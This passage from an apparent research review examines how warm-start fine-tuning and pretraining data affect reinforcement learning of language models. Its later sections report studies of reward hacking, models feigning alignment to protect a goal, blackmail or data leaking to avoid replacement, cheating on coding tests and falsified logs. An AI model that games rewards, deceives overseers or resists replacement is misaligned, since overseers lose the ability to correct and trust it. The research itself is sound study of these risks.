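The eight-copy result is hard to reconcile with the simple model, in which the average update never lowers the average reward. The result could be luck. GRPO produced the same winners as PPO for both 150M models in the table, but they would agree on both about one time in four if each winner were a coin toss.

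Memorisation is another possibility. The rewards came from GSM8K's training questions, but the reported accuracies are for its test questions. The model had been trained on eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1, which derives partly from those training questions, and only one pass over TinyGSM. It may therefore have been more accurate in the OpenMathInstruct1 format on the training questions. Measuring each format's accuracy on those questions would test this.

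The bandit model, with its fixed rewards, cannot explain the 1B result, because in that model a behaviour that starts out both rarer and less rewarded cannot become dominant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. If so, its accuracy in that format must have grown during RL, by an amount that was not evident from its initial accuracy.

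A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety under PPO. When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.01, TinyGSM still dominated, but some answers in ordinary language remained and single-attempt accuracy was about the same. By the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, the starting split between formats is kept on questions where both are equally accurate. Where their accuracy differs by ten points, a weight of 0.01 looks too weak to preserve both, since the odds in favour of the better format would be multiplied by 22,000. Under GRPO, the same weight didn't preserve the minority format. They think the two results differ because their PPO code subtracts the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code puts it in the loss.

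They also tried expert iteration, which shifted the model only mildly towards one format. In each round, the model sampled 64 answers per question, and the researchers fine-tuned the *original* model on the distinct correct ones. Because every round restarted from the same model, a feedback loop had little chance to build up. Removing duplicates probably weakened it further by making common answers count for less.

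### Raising or lowering one starting probability

Changing a pretraining mix changes many things about a model at once. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) instead changed the probability of one exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on film quotes, 20% of which were the target line, and trained another copy to avoid the line. RL then rewarded only answers that contained the exact line, with a deduction for extra text.

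| Model | Unmodified model, before and after RL | Copy taught the line, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

The copies trained to avoid the line never produced it in 10,000 samples, before or after RL. Among the others, the starting probability mattered a lot when it was below 1% but hardly at all when it was above 3%. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly, the same pattern as in the softmax model.

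Clay and colleagues count the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but it may have needed more training. In the softmax model without GRPO's division by the spread, a rare behaviour that has become twenty times as common has completed about 95% of the training needed to reach its abrupt rise. The same amount of training would take a behaviour from 0.31% to about 0.8%, close to the 0.71% measured for Qwen2-1.5B. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two language models are different.

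A repeat of the test used a problem from AIME 2025 that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got the answer, 117, in 3.9% of attempts. RL on this one problem raised that rate to 10.2%. In a copy first fine-tuned on the correct answer, RL raised the rate from 26.6% to 85.9%.

The unmodified model did far better with partial credit. A second language model checked each answer for five intermediate steps and gave more credit for later ones. With this reward, the unmodified model reached 92.2%, compared with 86.7% for the copy with the head start. Partial credit reinforces steps that the model already takes fairly often, which makes the complete solution less rare. A behaviour that is rare at the start can therefore still be learned if the grader rewards its parts. The same could be true of a complicated hack whose first steps also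 raise the score.

Even with partial credit, the copy trained to avoid the correct answer, 117, never gave it. Its average reward rose to about 0.6. The grader gave 0.6 for 118, the result of counting one pair twice, so the model may have settled on that answer.

### Different methods for different problems

The *Echo Chamber* models came to use one format for nearly everything, but GSM8K questions are all similar. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a model two kinds of problem that call for different methods. Both involve arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping back to 0 after 10, with each number replaced by an arbitrary label.

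In an evaluation problem, the model is given a number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the operations and the result and must find the original number. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation. Backward reasoning undoes them from last to first, which suits inversion. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but with the less suitable one the model has to set up and solve an equation.

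The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 problems of two to five steps, using forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture. They then trained them with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on those longer problems.

| Reasoning in the warm start | Evaluation, before and after RL | Inversion, before and after RL | All, before and after RL |
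|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Mixed | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model with the mixed warm start initially picked a method at random, but within about 40 steps of RL it learned to match the method to the problem. If RL had made it use a single method throughout, its accuracy would have stalled below 60%. When the researchers made 75% or 90% of the RL problems evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. Someone who saw only that overall share might conclude that RL had strengthened a general habit of forward reasoning.

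The bandit model can represent this if each kind of problem has its own softmax. On each kind of problem, one method gets far more reward than the other, so the policy learns to use that method there. For reward hacking, this makes the earlier case of separate preferences for each task more plausible. In that case, hacks spread faster, but only on tasks that the model can't do honestly.

Training didn't always produce this matching. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried four combinations of group size and KL penalty at each of two learning rates. At the lower rate, the mixed model's final reward was between 96% and 98% in all four. At a rate five times higher, it was 96% in one and between 51% and 54% in the other three, about what a model limited to one method would get. Larger and noisier updates may have committed the model to one method before it learned to distinguish the problems.

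The backward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0% because it got better at a method it already used. A bandit with fixed rewards cannot represent this kind of improvement. The gain occurred only when the RL problems were harder than the warm-start problems. After RL on problems of two to five steps, accuracy on the longer inversion problems fell to 25.6%. The training problems can therefore affect which behaviour eventually earns the most reward, even when the starting policy is the same.

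### Where the probability goes in chess

A chess position has a short list of legal moves, so researchers can track the probability of each one during training. Shen and colleagues did this with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on human games and warm-started them on reasoning traces made of possible continuations. They then trained the models with GRPO on puzzles with one best move at each step. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found all the best moves.

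One hypothesis was that RL simply sharpens the warm-start policy by raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling. Sharpening described the average change, but the fit was only moderate, and the best power varied widely between positions.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In other positions, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the wrong move the model already preferred became more likely.

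Training strengthened the models' wrong first choices, whereas in the bandit model the average update pushes hardest against the most common mistake. But the models had never trained on these test puzzles, so every change carried over from other positions. On easy training puzzles, the model's first choice is often right, and rewarding it may teach the network to rely more on its first choice everywhere. A similar mechanism could make a model more confident in a bad habit on tasks where it is never rewarded for that habit.

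The study also measured how the amount of pretraining affected RL, using 36 combinations of pretraining and RL amounts. Models with a lower pretraining loss, which predicted human moves better, scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the lowest RL compute level tested and −0.99 at the highest. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Pretraining loss predicted the score after extensive RL better than it predicted the score just before RL, so the score before RL doesn't reflect everything that pretraining contributes.

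### When the reward is a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains in one model family even when a coin toss determined the reward. The averaged equations predict no change in this case, because all behaviours earn the same reward on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which it scored 49.4% before this training.

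| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A specified wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Before RL, 65% of its answers included code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about ten percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

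Using code more often improves accuracy only if the model uses it well. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4%, but the same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers and was less accurate when it did. Rewarding correct answers made that model use code less, so an informative reward overcame its very strong initial tendency to use code.

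It is harder to explain why rewards assigned by coin toss would favour a common habit at all. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far one update can move the policy. They proposed this as a hypothesis in June 2025 and made it their main explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026. If the cap is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can't become 20% more likely. The cap therefore never limits its increases, but it does limit its decreases. Even if increases and decreases are equally common, the token will tend to become more likely. When the team removed clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably. Runs with different random seeds improved or deteriorated, as we would expect from random drift.

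Others dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes research that found the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how spread out the policy is.

Another explanation is contamination, where the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training on incorrect rewards activated memorised answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. In the original study, rewards based on something other than the correct answer changed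 Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data.

Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat what better prompting alone can achieve. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could substantially raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score.

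The effect also depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards on 10,000 general chat prompts barely raised its score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it on another. They argue that training on a narrow set of prompts reinforces whatever the model already tends to do on them, which helps if the model is usually right. Their results with OLMo 3 do not fit this explanation well. That model started at 86% on GSM8K, yet random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut its score to about 32%, while its scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points.

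Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. They compared an OLMo 2 model at the end of pretraining with a copy that had received 5 billion more tokens of midtraining. Both models trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set of answers. On answers written by the earlier model, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later model, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

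Individual runs varied widely around the averages. The later model started at 13.5%, and its best run reached 80%. Picking out that run requires knowing the right answers, so random rewards alone could not reliably improve a model.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a midtrained OLMo 2 model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction apparently brought out mathematical behavior that random updates could strengthen by chance.

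They also found two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before RL. When rewarded for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Their starting success rates alone would not have predicted this difference.

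## What warm-start fine-tuning changes before reinforcement learning

Accuracy before RL can also be a poor guide when two checkpoints differ only in their warm start. A warm start makes the behaviours in its transcripts more likely and concentrates the policy on fewer possible answers. The policy narrows because standard fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every example, even those the model already reproduces easily, which lowers the probability of the alternatives.

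The table compares three invented starting policies by how often a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, and so is useful for training.

| Starting policy | Success rate on each prompt | Average accuracy | Groups with successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm start | 1% on all prompts | 1% | 8% |
| Short warm start | 20% on all prompts | 20% | 83% |
| Long warm start | 97% on a quarter, 1% on the rest | 25% | 11% |

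The short warm start makes useful groups about eleven times as common. The long one produces a more accurate model but loses nearly all of that gain, because the model gives almost the same answer to a given prompt every time, right on some prompts and wrong on others.

Narrowing also affects the balance between working methods. If nine in ten of the working examples use a loop, the warm-started model might produce a working loop 45% of the time, working recursion 5% of the time and a failure 50% of the time. In the softmax model with exact gradients, RL then raises the loop from 9 times as likely as recursion to about 80 times as likely by the time the failure rate falls to 1%.

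### Priming useful habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration of the first effect in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used PPO to train two base models of similar size on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before RL, Qwen checked its work and backed out of dead ends much more often than Llama.

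The team then fine-tuned Llama on transcripts that showed these habits. After this, the same RL raised its score to match or exceed Qwen's. Transcripts with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the habits. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, the model's score again levelled off at 30% to 35%. The warm start therefore seems to have helped by making the habits common enough for RL to reinforce, rather than by teaching the model correct answers or longer responses.

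When the transcripts showed four habits together, RL amplified checking and backtracking but reduced setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Yet each of the two reduced habits survived RL when the transcripts paired it with backtracking alone. This may be because the reward applies to the whole attempt, so RL can reinforce a habit that neither helps nor harms when it appears alongside one that helps.

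Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result from further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits. Pretraining on the same amount of text with few signs of the habits brought little improvement.

Later researchers turned priming into a general method. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds chosen behaviours to the fine-tuning data. According to its analysis, for RL to work well, the model's success rate must provide a useful signal and training on one example must improve performance on others. *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues) also teaches models selected reasoning patterns before RL. For agents that use tools, *ASTER* (2026) compared five starting points and found that transcripts dense with tool use kept the model's behaviour most varied during RL and improved its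 final performance.

A warm start may not always be necessary. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of checking and backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after RL alone. But the model's developer had already instruction-trained it, so the examples don't show that RL can produce these habits without such training. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), which trained a model to summarise users' preferences, reward rose steadily only with a warm start.

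### Fine-tuning for too long

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper, Aphale and Liu (2026) measured the effects of lengthening the warm start. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved it at five points, between one and nearly six passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 GRPO updates, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

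They also measured each checkpoint's *entropy* before RL at the first token of the answer, averaged over 40 test problems. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token, and it rises as the model spreads probability over more options.

| Passes through the data | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL, fuller test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
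| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Longer fine-tuning generally made the model more accurate before RL, but its best pass@10 during RL fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. The most accurate checkpoint was the worst one for RL. Peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with accuracy before RL. Accuracy therefore predicted the outcome about as well as entropy did, but in the opposite direction from what developers usually assume. Both measures change with the length of fine-tuning, so these runs can't isolate the effect of entropy.

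The size of the reversal is uncertain. The figures recorded during RL come from 20 attempts per problem, and in a fuller test after RL, with 128 attempts, the shortest and longest warm starts were only 4.4 points apart. That test also showed that RL had lowered pass@10 at every depth, from 66.3% to 59.7% after the shortest warm start and from 70.0% to 55.3% after the longest.

Aphale and Liu explain the reversal by a loss of variation in reward. If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the average squared advantage in a group of G attempts is

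p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G

With groups of eight, more than half the groups have identical rewards once the success rate p falls below 8.3%. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint started well above 8.3%, but its accuracy had dropped to 2% by update 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups produce no update.

Missing updates can explain why the model failed to recover, but not why its accuracy fell. Aphale and Liu suggest that a narrow policy produces nearly identical attempts, and that weight decay and leftover momentum in the optimiser then degrade the model further. But identical attempts don't by themselves lower average accuracy, and in the bandit model the average update always raises it. The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, while the 2% is an average over many.

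A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, did not show the reversal. Aphale and Liu tested it at four depths, from one to nearly six passes. Before RL, it solved between 35% and 41% of problems in one attempt, at least four times the 8.3% threshold. RL slightly improved pass@10 at every depth, to between 84.1% and 88.4%. The result fits the threshold account, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining, and either difference could explain it.

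### Can a narrowed checkpoint recover?

Aphale and Liu tried two remedies on the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint. A KL penalty of 0.01 during RL lowered its best pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%. Label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of the target probability over the whole vocabulary during fine-tuning, raised accuracy before RL to 60%, but the best pass@10 during RL was only 21.4%. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1, so if the two tests are comparable, the model lost most of its ability within the first 50 updates. They tested each remedy with only one random seed and one untuned setting, so other versions might still work.

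Extra entropy is useful only if it makes plausible answers more likely, but label smoothing raises the probability of every token, including nonsense. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead trains the model partly to match a softened version of its own predictions. This raised the score after GRPO from 53.7% to 58.7%.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescued an over-trained model. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 passes. Training for 32 passes instead of 2 cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. It raised the average score before RL from 9.1% to 10.0%, but lowered the score after RL from 17.0% to 14.9%.

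Before starting RL again, they averaged the over-trained model's weights with those of the base model. This alone brought the score after RL back to 17.0%. Resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions raised it to 17.5%, even though the repaired model scored only 5.4% before RL. The repair requires access to the base model. Averaging also halves every change that fine-tuning made to the weights, so it could weaken behavior the developer wanted to keep.

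Liu and colleagues found that the over-trained model had larger gradients during RL than the moderately trained one, although its weights moved less. This doesn't fit the idea that the learning signal disappears. They attribute the problem to overconfident predictions and to weights that fine-tuning had pushed into a region where further training works badly. The effect varied by task. In a test with tool-using agents, long fine-tuning lowered the final score on retail tasks from 78.3% to 70.3% but raised it on airline tasks from 16.1% to 19.9%.

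### When to stop

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, an ICLR 2026 paper, recommends stopping the warm start when the model's answers are most varied instead of when they are most accurate. It measures variety by entropy and by self-BLEU, which scores how much wording the answers share. In its experiments, a model could drift too far from the base model before the usual signs of overfitting appeared. On mathematics benchmarks, the checkpoints with the most varied answers consistently gave better results after RL.

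The paper also introduces a training loss that works similarly within each transcript. It limits learning on individual tokens and short sequences according to how probable they already are, so the model can still learn new patterns while drifting less from the base model on the rest.

When to stop fine-tuning can depend on whether diversity is measured by entropy or by the gain from extra attempts. Of the three checkpoints Liu and colleagues measured, the one with the least fine-tuning had the highest entropy, but the moderately trained one gained the most from extra attempts.

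Another approach is to decide for each example when to stop training on it. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) drops the examples whose loss has fallen furthest since fine-tuning began, so later updates concentrate on answers to which the model still assigns low probability. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, this raised pass@16 by up to 16.8 points on coding tests but made no difference on one mathematics benchmark. Single-attempt accuracy after GRPO rose by up to 3.9 points.

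Developers can also choose more varied examples. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compared two sets of correct solutions from one pool, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. After the same RL, the model trained on the varied set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 for kinds of puzzle absent from the warm start. In a separate test before RL, training on the varied set led to both successes and failures on 54.7% of mathematics prompts, compared with 46.9% for the similar set, despite slightly lower accuracy. This supports the mixed-reward explanation, but the test had only 64 prompts, so the difference is five prompts. The puzzle comparison also uses single runs.

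Higher accuracy before RL is not always a bad sign. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) found that longer warm starts reduced the gain from RL but rarely changed which checkpoint was best after it. Other work has found that rankings can reverse after RL, for different reasons. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on short examples could improve scores before RL but often led to worse results after it. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces some reversals to example steps that the model would rarely take on its own, and changes how much each step counts.

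Pass@k with many attempts may help a developer choose between checkpoints of similar accuracy. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found this for robot policies, but the measure could not rank all checkpoints, because some early ones overtook more accurate ones only after a lot of RL. It would also have been little use for Aphale and Liu's Qwen checkpoints, whose pass@64 before RL ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2%.

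### Conservative preference training and reward hacking

These studies evaluate a starting policy by how well RL improves its performance. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether the training before RL affects reward hacking. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its β setting controls how strongly it keeps the model close to a reference policy. One might expect a higher β, which makes the model more conservative, to reduce exploitation of a flawed reward.

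The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at three values of β, then continued with RL on grade-school mathematics problems. Three smaller models supplied the reward by predicting which answers people would prefer. To measure hacking damage, the team took this predicted reward and the model's actual accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and added up the amounts by which predicted reward exceeded accuracy. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

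Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the policy and makes its answers less varied, that the reward models then disagree more about those answers, and that RL exploits their errors. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But entropy before RL was almost the same at all three β settings, between 0.81 and 0.82, and in the proof in the paper's appendix entropy rises with β, when the first step requires it to fall. The more conservative models' answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, where one would expect the predictions to be more reliable.

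The penalty for leaving the starting policy during RL also increased with β, so RL, rather than the preference training, could have caused some of the difference. The experiment used only three settings, and if β had no effect, their damage scores would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

The damage measure is unreliable too. For most of training, the predicted reward was behind actual accuracy, and at the lowest β the gap reached about minus three million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy of zero. Repeating the experiment with the same RL penalty at every β, several seeds and a direct count of hacked answers would be a much better test of whether conservative training makes hacking worse.

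## Whether alignment instilled before reinforcement learning survives it

Sahoo and colleagues tested one way of making a model more cautious before RL. Geodesic Research is asking more broadly whether anything done before RL can keep a model aligned through a long run with flawed rewards.

### The case for acting early

Geodesic thinks that long RL on agent tasks may be the most important source of misalignment. Such training can favour flattering the user, appearing to succeed, or taking unauthorised actions to finish a task. Later training may fail to remove these habits, and a more capable model may be able to protect them from it. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that a model that picks up the wrong goal early in post-training might pretend to be aligned so that training doesn't change the goal. A model that starts close to the intended values has less opportunity to acquire such a goal.

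The argument also depends on two features of RL that the toy models capture. RL can't reinforce a disposition that the model never draws on, and it won't correct a bad motive that gets as much reward as a good one.

Geodesic wants a starting model that rarely tries misaligned ways of thinking and resists learning them if training rewards them. If the model does learn a bad habit, Geodesic wants it not to carry over to new situations or spread into general misalignment. The toy models are relevant to how often a model tries misaligned ways of thinking, but they can't represent one bad habit spreading to others.

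The opposing view is that long-run incentives matter more than the starting policy. In Geodesic's own model of honest work and hacking, a good start only delays the hack. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives reasons to expect strong pressure in practice. RL rewards outcomes, so it reinforces reasoning that achieves them well, and such reasoning may lead a model to seek resources or protect itself whatever its final goal. Developers may also use as much computation for RL as for pretraining, with very different data, so the character that earlier training produced can drift.

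Mathematically, either view can be right, depending on whether the bad disposition receives more reward than the good one and how long training lasts.

Geodesic plans to test this on Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model that it considers roughly as capable as OpenAI's o4-mini. The team will apply different alignment methods during midtraining and SFT, then train the models on agent tasks and measure how well they resist misalignment. A reader of the announcement objected that researchers can build such tests only from reward flaws they have thought of, and that unanticipated flaws may be more dangerous.

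### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

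The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Scenarios that the documents covered | Scenarios held out from the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
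| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The held-out scenarios are the more convincing test, because a model could do well on the others by memorizing similar stories. Documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices on the held-out scenarios from 40% to 6%, while documents about misaligned AI made no difference. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after.

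The experiments did not include RL with checkable rewards. SFT and DPO, as used here, train on fixed examples, so a model can't reinforce a habit by repeatedly sampling it. The result therefore shows that the effect of pretraining can survive a lot of later training, but it doesn't show whether the effect survives the feedback loop in the toy models.

The model trained on text about misaligned AI was also *less* misaligned after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a behaviour's starting probability doesn't fully predict how training will change it, because two models that behave similarly at the start can respond differently to the same training.

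Developers don't need to add the documents from the start of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models that saw them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time after post-training. Models that saw about a tenth as many, in a short extra stage at the end, did so 15.2% of the time. The small difference suggests that the documents' content mattered more than their timing, at least within base-model training.

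The evaluation was a simple, single-turn choice between two options, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test that adds the missing RL stage. Korbak and colleagues made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, one on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and one on neither. Each set contained about 340 million tokens.

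All three versions then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training, which could have hidden or magnified the effect of the documents. After training, the three versions scored similarly on tests of science and programming.

On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the version trained on documents about aligned AI did best and the version trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the scenarios held out from the documents.

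The ranking mostly disappeared in seven chat evaluations, which included tests of deception, harmful advice and willingness to remove safety checks. The version trained on text about aligned AI and the one trained on text about misaligned AI scored about the same on five of them. The first was less likely to blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

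Both versions did at least as well in chat as the one trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. This would also fit the surprising improvement in the model that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about misaligned AI.

The agentic evaluations tested whether models secretly broke rules and whether they cheated on coding problems they could not solve honestly. Average scores did not differ significantly between versions. The version trained on text about aligned AI did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs but worst on one that involved checking a long document. With one training run per version, some of these differences could be due to chance.

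In the chat evaluations, additional RL changed the scores more than the documents did. This supports the view that RL can matter more than the starting policy, but here RL mostly improved alignment. Scores improved during RL on every chat evaluation except blackmail.

The experiment showed no sign of the strong amplification that the hidden-disposition model predicts for dispositions that earn equal reward. OpenAI's versions did not steadily move apart during RL. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, two of the versions' scores stayed level or fell slightly, while the version trained on text about misaligned AI improved and then got worse.

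But the documents may not have created a difference that RL could amplify. They could have changed how the models answered questions about AI without changing the dispositions they used to solve mathematics and coding problems. Also, RL can only amplify a difference if there are failures for it to remove. If the models already solved most of the training tasks before RL, any change could be too small to see in these evaluations.

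The experiment provides even less evidence about how long alignment instilled before RL can keep a model from adopting a hack that earns more reward. To test that, researchers would need to use RL tasks that reward a known hack and count how often each version of the model attempts it before RL begins.

OpenAI also tried only one kind of document, a fictional scenario about an AI's choice. Demonstrations of good behaviour or explanations of a model's specification might work better. The 340 million tokens may also have been too few. Documents about AI safety could make a model better at recognising tests, in which case good scores would overstate its alignment.

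### The same demonstrations, with different explanations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents that explain the reasons for a model's behaviour. Their simplest experiment involved cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which someone might have because they value affordability or because they favour things associated with America.

The team trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. It then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

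This is close to the hidden-disposition model, because the training data fit both values equally well and the earlier documents determined which one the language model learned. The cheese conversations also strengthened the value, since models that had read only the documents showed it less. Ordinary Bayesian updating could also explain this strengthening without a rich-get-richer effect, because a model that values affordability is more likely to prefer cheap cheese than one that doesn't.

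In a more realistic experiment, the team tested models as company email agents that learn they may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking data or harming someone. The figures are average rates of misaligned behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

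The demonstrations were simple single-turn conversations, so the models had to apply what they learned to a very different setting. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

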